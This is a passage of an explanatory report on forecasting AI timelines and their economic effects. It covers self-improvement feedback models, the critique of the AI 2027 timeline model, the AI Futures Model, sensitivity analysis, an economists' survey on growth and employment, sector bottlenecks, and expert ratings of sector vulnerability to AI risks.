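|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 13% less | 15% more |
| First three doublings | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| First ten doublings | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

After three doublings, the two cases are only ten months apart, so early data would barely distinguish them. Yet software would be a thousand times as efficient within six years in one case and only after twenty in the other. Taken literally, the equation with f = 1.2 reaches infinity in less than eight years. Some physical or mathematical limit would stop the growth first, but the equation does not include one.

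*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares the same two forces as a ratio, like the reproduction number of an epidemic. In the notation above, the ratio is f ÷ d, and improvements compound when it exceeds 1. More money or chips can raise the pace k without changing the ratio, so very fast progress is not evidence that AI is amplifying its own progress. A group of laboratories can also exceed 1 together when none of them would alone. For example, if each of two laboratories has a ratio of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains 0.4 from the other's, their combined ratio is 1.1.

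Burtsev also includes a delay, because developers have to build an improvement into a new system before it can help with research. With a ratio of 1.2 and a six-month development cycle, a small extra gain in capability would take at least about 1.9 years to double, however many researchers and chips a company had. A model without this delay can overstate how suddenly the loop speeds up progress.

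### Are today's loops strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated whether AI research has reached such a threshold. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even if staff and computing power stop growing. In their calculation, it requires

(return to research) × (response of research to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

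The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of the effort behind it. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. They estimate the response of capability to efficiency at about 6.5, using the relationship between training computation and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The remaining number must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic more than about 15 percent more productive at research.

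To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. The models are 16 ECI points apart. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this comes to

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or about 9 percent per point. The loop is then a little under 60 percent as strong as it needs to be. A loop below the threshold can still speed up AI progress, as it may have done recently at Anthropic, but the acceleration would not sustain itself without more staff and chips.

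Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would put the loop even further from the threshold. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI went from barely useful to widely used in AI research, so the latest ECI points may have had a larger effect than the earlier ones. Two of these researchers, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The result is reasonable evidence that AI had not been sustaining its own acceleration over that period as a whole, but weak evidence about the next two years.

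Even a loop that crossed the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and further work on that process would save almost nothing. If AI couldn't improve the other process, progress would speed up and then stall. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest speeds up until they are bare. A set of scenarios should include a temporary speedup like this, which a model with fixed f and d can't produce.

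An acceleration could also be limited to some abilities. AI systems might become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as much at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities.

### The curve behind AI 2027

A dispute over *AI 2027* shows how much a forecast can depend on the shape of an assumed trend. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were later. They published the scenario with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do the work of an AI company's best programmers far faster and in many copies.

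The simpler version of the model started from an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40 percent probability to steady doublings. They gave another 40 percent to the kind of curve behind the OECD's "Progress Accelerates", on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. In titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger, a computational physicist, worked out the formula for this curve:

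H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt ÷ T₀)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − α)),

where H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the reduction, here 0.1. The horizon becomes infinite when t reaches T₀ ÷ α, or 45 months. H₀ does not affect that date.

Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, the threshold used by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters. The curve reaches that threshold in about 37 months from a starting horizon of 15 minutes, and in about 45 months from 15 nanoseconds. A starting horizon sixty billion times shorter therefore delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. If the horizon instead doubled steadily every 4.5 months, the delay would be more than thirteen years. A Reddit user entered 15 nanoseconds into the full simulation, which also included speed-ups from AI research, and still got a most likely date in 2026.

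In the runs that used this curve, its shape largely determined the result. The forecasters also set α at 10 percent in every run, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. The spread of dates from thousands of runs therefore left out much of the uncertainty that mattered, even though it looked like a full account.

The forecasters expected the trend to bend upwards, partly because a programmer who can do a month-long project may need few new skills for a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two could be a bigger step. titotal doubted this, partly because AI systems have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Even if the trend does bend upwards, many different curves could describe it. titotal fitted two of them to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other only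 a few months. Eleven data points were too few to determine which curve to use.

When titotal ran the model backwards, it also implied that AI progress was about 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022. That conflicts with a separate estimate by one of the forecasters, who thought AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30 percent. Anyone can check a model against the past in this way without waiting for its forecast to resolve.

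In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project accepted that the model had important limitations and some outright errors, but argued that modelling combined with intuition is still better than intuition alone. After it corrected the problems raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the median in the simpler version of the model, with Lifland's parameters, moved from August 2027 to November 2029.

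The forecasters published their code and a written description of their method, so a stranger could find mistakes that would have stayed hidden if they had only stated an opinion. Zvi Mowshowitz praised the exchange for this reason in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. But corrections alone moved the median by more than two years, so it should never have looked precise.

### The AI Futures Model

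In December 2025 the group published a new model with three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, which could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The model extends METR's time horizon until it reaches a length the forecaster considers sufficient. It also accounts for help from AI itself and for slower growth in staff and computing power. The main parameters include the required horizon and how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last.

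Faster coding doesn't automatically speed up research, because a company has limited computing power for experiments. The second stage therefore concerns research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. It ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can run AI research alone. The third stage covers self-improvement up to artificial superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the margin between those humans and a typical professional.

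If better taste were the only source of progress in the third stage, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20 percent longer than the last in the median case. But the doublings got faster in 38 percent of the simulations, which is in effect the model's probability of a self-accelerating loop driven by taste alone. In 17 percent, they sped up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 13 years when each takes 20 percent longer than the last, and about 19 months when each takes 70 percent as long as the last.

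A simulation also makes conditional forecasts easy, because the forecaster can discard every run that fails the condition and count again. When the AI Futures Project kept only the runs with a superhuman coder in 2027, the share with very sharp acceleration rose from 17 to 35 percent. It rose partly because the group assumed that AI that learns coding quickly will also tend to learn research taste quickly. Kokotajlo doubts the link between early arrival and sharp acceleration. He suspects that a late breakthrough might lead to a faster takeoff, because far more computing power would be available by then.

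The published forecasts combine counts of model runs with the forecaster's own adjustments. With Lifland's parameters, 43 percent of runs went from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years, but he raised his forecast probability to 60 percent because the model left out the automation of chip production and the wider economy. He also moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. These adjustments are sensible, but they reintroduce the unaided judgement that the model was meant to limit.

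The new model's date for a superhuman coder was about five years later than the old one's when both used Lifland's median parameters and the upward-bending curve. The AI Futures Project attributed the change to several causes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Smaller benefits from AI in research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
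| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Including the computing power needed for experiments | 1 year |

The two-year item arose partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns, the d in the feedback equation. In that model, if AI doubled the speed of research, software progress also doubled and stayed at the faster pace forever. The group says improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

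A few months later, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In that update, the group estimated that time horizons had recently been doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. A shorter doubling time directly makes the forecast date earlier, so it probably explains part of the change. In December, Kokotajlo had thought it more likely than not that progress would slow within a year or two, and had said he would move his forecast earlier if it didn't.

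### Finding the assumptions that matter

Sensitivity analysis can show which assumptions deserve the most scrutiny. The simplest method changes one input at a time and leaves the rest at their central values. In the nine-run example, the central case takes 49 months. Changing only the doubling time gives a range of 28 to 84 months, and changing only the number of doublings gives 28 to 70.

According to METR, changing one parameter in the AI Futures Model, how much harder or easier each doubling gets, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo reported a smaller effect with his own parameters. When he replaced the upward-bending trend with steady doublings, the predicted arrival moved back five years, to 2034. When he also assumed a four-month doubling time, it moved to 2030.

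The same method exposes a weak point in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they cite other estimates that range widely. Changing only this number changes how much each ECI point must add to research effort:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Required gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
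| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

The estimated gain was 9 percent, so with tenfold growth today's loops would already meet the condition. That reverses the headline result.

But changing one input at a time doesn't show what happens when several are wrong together. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, so total research effort may be growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. If effort grew fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, the required gain would be about 11 percent, and the loop would fall short again. In the nine-run example, the shortest wait (16 months) and the longest (120 months) appear only when both inputs change.

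Variance-based analysis, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol developed, varies all the inputs together. Variance measures how widely results are spread around their average. The share that belongs to an input X is

variance of (average result for each value of X) ÷ variance of all results.

In the nine-run example, the doubling time accounts for 56 percent of the variance and the number of doublings for 37 percent. The other 7 percent comes from their interaction, since an extra doubling adds more time when doublings are slow. Learning the true doubling time would therefore reduce the forecaster's uncertainty more, on average, than learning the required horizon.

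These shares depend on the distributions the forecaster chose. If she had fixed the doubling time at seven months, its share would be zero, however wrong the figure was. A variance-based analysis of the AI 2027 model would also have given α a share of zero, because α was 10 percent in every run. The method is most useful after someone has identified which numbers the model holds fixed.

### When the model itself may be wrong

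Running more simulations reduces only the error from random sampling. If 38 percent of 1,000 runs end in a self-accelerating loop, the 95 percent margin of error is about three percentage points either way. With a million runs, it shrinks to about a tenth of a point, even if the model's equations are badly wrong.

Better data can narrow the distributions of the inputs, but may not show which equations are right. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in an appendix. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and T the computing power used for training. Many models assume that capability equals A × T. But better algorithms may help only when a developer has enough computing power to exploit them. An extreme version of this idea is

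capability = min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose A and T have always been equal and both now stand at 10. Both formulas give a capability of 100, and they would have agreed at every earlier date. If automated research then makes algorithms a hundred times better while computing power stays the same, capability rises to 10,000 under the usual formula and remains at 100 under the other. Neither formula is likely to be exactly right, although there is evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. Data from a period when A and T grew together can't settle the question, and automated AI research is precisely the case in which they might separate.

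A forecaster can treat the choice of formula as one more uncertainty, much as Cotra did with her six hypotheses. If rapid progress has a 50 percent chance under the usual formula and a 5 percent chance under the other, weighting them equally gives a combined probability of 27.5 percent. This rises to 41 percent if the usual formula gets 80 percent of the weight and falls to 14 percent if it gets 20 percent. The weights are again a matter of judgement, so publishing the result for each formula alongside the combined figure is more informative.

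People other than the modellers should also test the equations. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to challenge the core assumptions of influential AI forecasting models and compare the models' predictions with events, as happens in climate science and macroeconomics. For now, volunteers do much of this work. One of them, titotal, examined the AI 2027 model in his spare time.

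## How does a capability shift reach different sectors?

Forecasting when AI will be able to do a job is different from forecasting when employers will use it, or what will happen to the people who do the job now. Karger and colleagues designed their survey to separate these questions by asking what the American economy would look like in 2030 and 2050 under each of their three scenarios for AI capability. The answers show how much change forecasters expect almost immediately, by 2030, and after two more decades of adoption, by 2050.

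The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Answering took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3 percent of the experts who received an invitation finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to responses from under-represented experience levels and regions. The weighting had the largest effect on forecasts of how many people will work, which became more extreme.

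Respondents could win prizes for well-explained forecasts but not for accurate ones. The survey also displayed historical data prominently beside the questions, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have biased the answers towards the past. If so, it probably made the forecasts for rapid progress especially inaccurate, since the past is a poorer guide in that case.

### Growth and employment in each scenario

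The economists' probabilities below are averages, and they refer to the scenario that an expert panel would judge the closest match to 2030. The other figures are medians.

| Scenario for 2030 | Probability | Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | Labour-force participation, 2030 | Labour-force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
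| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 59.3% | 55.0% |
| Unconditional | | 2.5% | 2.5% | 61.0% | 58.3% |

Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 percent in January 2025, and economists expect it to fall even if AI progresses slowly, partly because the population is ageing.

In the rapid scenario, the economists forecast a large but not unprecedented change. American economic growth averaged about 4 percent a year between 1951 and 1973, and annual labor force participation was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, before many women entered the workforce. AI experts expected faster growth in that scenario, with a median of 5.3 percent a year for 2045–2049, and superforecasters expected 4.0 percent. No group's median was close to the 30 percent annual growth that some researchers have discussed.

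Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050 in the rapid scenario. They subtract labor force participation in the rapid scenario from participation in the slow one, which gives 4.2 percentage points. That is about 11 million of today's 270 million American adults, which they round down to 10 million. But the two scenarios would probably differ in ways other than AI progress, so the gap doesn't isolate AI's effect.

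The unemployment rate would barely reflect this change. Economists expect it to be 6 percent in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, compared with 5 percent without assuming any particular pace of progress. The rate excludes people who have stopped looking for work, so a government that watched only unemployment could miss millions of people leaving the labour force.

The economists were also very uncertain about their median forecasts. For growth in 2045–2049 after rapid progress, their typical 80 percent range ran from 1.0 to 7.0 percent. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions and found about a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation would fall below 45 percent by 2050. Tens of millions of people would leave work in that case, and planning for the median would be poor preparation for it.

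### White-collar, blue-collar and service work

The economists also forecast how the labour force would divide among broad groups of occupations:

| Share of the labour force | 2025 | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar (business and analytical) | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| Blue-collar (skilled trades and industry) | 13% | 11% | 8% |
| Care and service | 46% | 52.5% | 57% |

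The remainder consists mostly of public-sector workers, farm workers and the unemployed.

The blue-collar share falls most, even though language models are best known for office work. That share was already shrinking, and the rapid scenario includes robots that can work in any factory.

After rapid progress, the white-collar share of the labour force would stay about the same, but fewer adults would work. Multiplying each occupation's share by the participation rate gives a rough estimate of the percentage of adults in each kind of work. White-collar workers would fall from about 13 percent of adults in 2025 to 11 percent in 2050, and blue-collar workers from 8 to 4 percent, while care and service workers would rise from 29 to 31 percent.

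Other groups are less sure than the economists that service work will absorb people. If AI progresses rapidly, AI experts expect care and service jobs to make up 49.8 percent of the labour force in 2050, while the public expects a decline to 42 percent. A retraining programme based on the economists' forecast could therefore prepare people for jobs that never appear.

About 72 percent of economists surveyed supported a programme offering displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for two years of retraining, and the median economist thought it would raise participation in 2030 by one percentage point in the rapid scenario. Several doubted that people could retrain as fast as AI advanced. Only 14 percent supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57 percent of the public.

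The survey found much less at the level of individual occupations. Each respondent ranked 10 of 43 occupational groups by how they expected employment to change between 2025 and 2030, and marked which would grow. Economists were most optimistic about personal service, personal care, health and military work, and least optimistic about clerks, machine operators and assemblers. They were slightly more pessimistic about most occupations when they assumed rapid AI progress, but the differences were not statistically significant. Their forecasts also did not follow a well-known measure of how many of an occupation's tasks language models could speed up.

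This doesn't show that AI will affect all occupations equally. On average, only about 16 economists judged each group, which is enough to detect only a large difference. Karger and colleagues also compared the share of economists who expected an occupation to grow, so one expected to shrink by 2 percent would look the same as one expected to shrink by half. And 2030 may be too soon for differences to appear, because the scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of that year.

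### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compiles fourteen published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's explanation for such gaps: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

The lowest forecast in the table comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He assumes that AI can affect 20 percent of tasks in the American economy, and that using it will be profitable for 23 percent of those within ten years. That leaves

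0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of all tasks.

He expects labour costs on those tasks to fall by an average of 27 percent. Since labour is only part of the cost of production, he calculates that productivity will rise by no more than 0.71 percent over the decade. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in contrast, model a world in which AI can do every task within 20 years. In their model, growth reaches about 18 percent a year and wages fall by about 85 percent. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares the same forecasts and also starts with which jobs AI can automate.

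These examples support Cunningham, but not completely. Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks, and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those. If all of them were profitable to automate, the share would rise from 4.6 to 20 percent, and his estimate would more than quadruple without any change in capability.

Karger and colleagues tested the claim on their own respondents. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's forecasts, pooled the distributions and split the total variance into four parts. For the economists' growth forecasts, the results were:

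| Source of variance | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals' uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Individuals' uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists' own uncertainty. They disagree with one another mainly about how AI would affect growth (16.1 percent of the variance) and very little about how capable AI will be (0.3 percent). For participation in 2050, the corresponding figures are 39.7 and 0.2 percent. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham had these two sources of disagreement reversed.

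The value in the last row of the table is tiny even though the economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. But they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030. Two economists who gave it 6.7 and 20 percent but agreed on everything else would therefore differ by only about 0.13 points in their average growth forecast. By comparison, the middle half of the economists' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ran from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, a range of 1.6 points.

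If people expected more dramatic effects, the same method could give the opposite answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects it to bring 8 percent growth, while the other gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth. Both expect much slower growth without rapid progress. In this example, disagreement about which scenario will occur accounts for 11 percent of the variance, and disagreement about growth within each scenario accounts for 3 percent.

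The analysis has weaknesses that could favour its conclusion. Respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their unconditional forecast, so Karger and colleagues had to treat slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. Any disagreement over which of those two is more likely then counts as disagreement about economics. This probably explains only a small part of the 16.1 percent, because the economists' growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress are close together. Respondents could also have imagined different AI systems when they read "rapid". Judging by the written explanations, most of those who departed from the scenario's description assumed better software and worse robots than it described.

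Some answers were also mathematically inconsistent. Suppose an economist's unconditional growth forecast has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so its variance is 1. She gives rapid progress a 30 percent chance, and her growth forecast for that scenario has a standard deviation of 2 points. The rapid scenario alone then contributes 0.3 × 2² = 1.2 to the variance, more than the total, so the other scenarios would need a negative variance. According to the paper's main text, 11 to 21 percent of economists' answers were inconsistent in this way, depending on the question, but the appendix table shows a range of about 6 to 16 percent. For the public, the share was as high as 42 percent.

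Karger and colleagues left these answers out of the decomposition. The example suggests that a forecaster is more likely to give such answers if she assigns rapid progress a high probability and is very unsure what it would bring. Excluding them may therefore have removed some of the people for whom the choice of scenario mattered most.

The two explanations probably apply to different groups. Economists like those in the survey mostly disagree about how much a capable AI would change the economy. But Acemoglu's forecast differs from Korinek and Suh's mainly because they make different assumptions about what AI will be able to do, and few of the survey's respondents held views as extreme as Korinek and Suh's forecast.

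### Which assumption changes the 2050 forecast?

Anyone who uses the survey can test whether it matters more to get the scenario probabilities right or the growth forecasts within each scenario. Combining the economists' forecasts for 2045–2049 gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 ≈ 2.6 percent.

These are medians, so the result is only an approximation. It is close to the economists' own unconditional median of 2.5 percent.

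| Change | Probability of rapid progress | Growth after rapid progress | Combined growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Double the probability of rapid progress | 28% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Use the AI experts' growth forecast for rapid progress | 14% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Both | 28% | 5.3% | 3.2% |

In the second and fourth rows, the slow and moderate scenarios lose probability in proportion. Doubling the probability of rapid progress is a realistic test because the LEAP panel's median economist gave it 20 percent in a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, compared with 10 percent in the original sample. Doubling it adds only about 0.15 points to growth. The probability would have to rise to about 38 percent to have the same effect as the AI experts' growth forecast.

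Replacing the 3.5 percent growth estimate for rapid progress with Korinek and Suh's 18 percent, without changing the probabilities, would raise the combined figure to 4.6 percent. The probability of rapid progress would then also matter a great deal, because each extra percentage point of probability would add about 0.16 points to growth, compared with 0.01 points using the economists' numbers. It therefore makes sense to ask what would happen in a scenario before spending months refining its probability.

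Small differences in growth also add up. An economy growing at 2.5 percent a year doubles in about 28 years, and one growing at 3.5 percent in about 20. Karger and colleagues project that American output in 2050 would be 25 percent larger on the rapid path than in their unconditional projection.

### Why some sectors change sooner

Economists who expected modest growth despite impressive AI most often cited slow and uneven adoption. In 2024, generative AI assisted with about 3 percent of American working hours. If AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects that share to be 24 percent in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. On that forecast, a sudden jump in capability would take decades to spread through the economy.

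How fast a capability shift reaches a sector depends partly on how much of the sector's work is physical. A company can give a new language model to every employee within days, but a builder who wants robots has to wait for someone to make and deliver them, and then needs someone to maintain them. Karger and colleagues report that economists also mentioned the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robotic factories. Physical limits can slow digital work too if there aren't enough chips to run the models.

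Regulation can delay adoption even when the technology is ready. In a study for the International Monetary Fund that Cunningham summarises, European rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy reduce the productivity gains from AI by more than 30 percent. The study assumes that the rules halve AI's usefulness in the work they cover, so its result is reliable only if that assumption is. Still, it shows why a forecast for one country may not apply to another with similar access to AI.

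Liability has a similar effect. An advertising agency can throw away a bad draft, but a hospital that acts on a wrong diagnosis may harm a patient and have to pay compensation. The hospital therefore has good reason to keep a doctor checking the AI system's diagnoses, even if the system makes fewer mistakes than doctors do. The number of patients the hospital can treat then depends on how fast the doctor can check.

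That is an example of a bottleneck, a task that limits how fast everything else can go. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

times as fast. With invented shares for three industries, and assuming that the tasks follow one another, the results are:

| Industry | Share of work AI can speed up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast |
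|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| Legal services | 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| House building | 15% | 1.16 times | 1.17 times |

A tenfold jump in AI's speed transforms customer support but barely changes house building. A forecaster of house building would learn far more from measuring the share of the work that AI can do than from another estimate of AI's speed.

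Bottlenecks can also make a change sudden. With AI 100 times as fast as a person, the customer support firm works about nine times as fast as before, because people still do a tenth of the work. If a later system can do that last tenth as well, the firm's speed jumps to 100 times what it was before AI. The new system might be only slightly more capable than the old one, so the forecaster needs to know which tasks people still do and what AI would need to take them over.

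Slow sectors also become a larger part of the economy. When AI makes software or legal advice cheaper, people may spend less on it in total and more on things that have not become cheaper, such as care. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and it reduces total growth because the sectors with little productivity growth count for more. In Cunningham's summary of work for the OECD, it is one of three effects that determine how much AI raises productivity overall. The survey's forecast that care and service jobs will expand fits this pattern.

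Past technologies give only a rough idea of how long AI adoption will take. According to Cunningham's notes, Goldman Sachs found that productivity booms usually began about 20 years after a breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted it. The long delay with electricity may be a poor guide, because factories had to rearrange their machines to benefit from electric motors, whereas many offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs. AI might also help firms reorganise, which electricity could not do. These are good reasons to expect shorter delays in office work, but they are weaker for construction or nursing.

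### What adoption looks like so far

Estimates of current AI adoption depend on what is counted. Cunningham cites a figure of less than 5 percent of American firms in early 2024. In the euro area, European Central Bank research from 2025 found that 75 percent of large firms used AI, but fewer than a quarter of employees used it regularly. A firm counts as an adopter even if only one department uses AI, so a forecast about adoption has to specify whether it means firms, workers or hours.

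Software is a useful early test because it has few physical or legal obstacles. Anthropic's engineers estimated that its Claude models made them about four times as productive, but scores on the company's own version of the ECI have risen only about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The two figures measure different things, and the first is probably too high, but the gap could arise if faster coding left researchers waiting for experiments to finish. If bottlenecks matter that much inside an AI company, they probably matter more in firms that have only begun to use AI.

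Evidence from the wider labour market is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers since generative AI became widespread. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, but these were not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI. Something else, such as weaker demand for junior staff, may explain part of the change. A 2026 study by Davis found that employment in highly exposed sectors had grown more slowly than elsewhere since late 2022, but wages had not fallen.

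So far, AI adoption across the economy as a whole has been roughly as slow as economists expect, although young workers in a few occupations may already be experiencing faster change. But these data come from a period when AI could do only part of most jobs, so they are weak evidence of how quickly firms would act if AI could do all of a job more cheaply than a person.

### Harm can arrive before adoption

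AI can affect a sector that hasn't adopted it. A bank that bans AI from its offices can still lose money to criminals who use it. Because criminals don't have to wait for regulators or retrain a workforce, the delay between a new capability and this kind of effect may be very short.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate how vulnerable 14 sectors were to harm, from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). The study used the Delphi method and the MIT AI Risk Repository's list of 24 risks, such as fraud, cyberattacks and the concentration of power. It ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three rounds.

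The experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. Finance stood out for fraud and security weaknesses, and national security for weapons and cyberattacks. Health care scored 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Hotels and restaurants, agriculture, manufacturing and the arts mostly scored 2 or 3. The experts agreed least about the sectors in the middle of the scale, where they were unsure how AI adoption would proceed.

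The study also used two scenarios that differ in policy but not in AI capability. In "Business as Usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. In "Pragmatic Mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Under "Business as Usual", they put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Under "Pragmatic Mitigations", five risks stayed above 10 percent, and all 24 stayed at 5 percent or more.

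Saeri and colleagues' results are only conditional forecasts, because they did not ask experts how likely each policy scenario was. For dangerous AI capabilities, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 percent with business as usual and about 12 percent with pragmatic mitigations. A reader who thinks the two scenarios equally likely would put the overall chance at about 17 percent. The description of pragmatic mitigations was only a sentence long, so the experts may have imagined quite different measures.

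These probabilities are probably too high. The experts specialised in AI risk and had no record of accurate forecasting. Each also rated the severity only of risks in their own areas, which they may worry about more than others do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. "Catastrophic" also covers a wide range of outcomes, since either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses would qualify. AI-assisted fraud could reach the financial threshold without killing anyone.

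The sector ratings are more useful than the probabilities because they depend less on how well experts can estimate rare events. They still contain no dates, so to forecast when a new AI model would affect a bank, an analyst would need separate estimates of how soon criminals could use it and how soon the bank could defend itself. Neither depends much on how quickly the bank adopts AI for its own work.

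## Can the method work without stable past regimes?

A scenario forecast needs both the chance of a new regime and a description of it. The American economy entered ten recessions between 1947 and 2004, so an economist can estimate the chance of another by counting. Nobody can do that for a regime that has never occurred. If something hasn't happened in twenty years, its yearly chance probably isn't 50 percent, but it could be 5 percent, one in a million or zero. The record also contains no evidence of what the new regime would be like.

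Whether a break is predictable depends on what information exists and who has it. *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2011) illustrates this with Captain Cook's arrival in New Zealand in October 1769. A Maori looking out to sea could never have predicted it, and had no words for some of the things on board, such as cannons. An observer on the Moon with a good enough telescope could have seen the ship coming.

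Castle and colleagues list six conditions for forecasting a break. The break must have a prior cause, relevant information about it must exist, and the forecaster must get that information in time. The forecaster also needs a model that uses the information, a way of choosing that model, and results accurate enough to be useful. Before the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, for example, stress was building up in the fault that caused it. Researchers later showed that this stress had been measurable, but forecasters didn't have the information at the time. Castle and colleagues could offer no clear example from economics of a break that anyone had forecast.

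Employees who can test an unreleased AI model are closer to the observer on the Moon than anyone outside the company. Outsiders mostly have to rely on past regimes or a substitute for them.

### Hamilton's model of recessions

The best-known statistical model of regimes comes from the economist James Hamilton's *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (1989), which treats the American economy as switching between a positive growth rate and a negative one. The current regime is a hidden state that economists have to infer from the growth figures.

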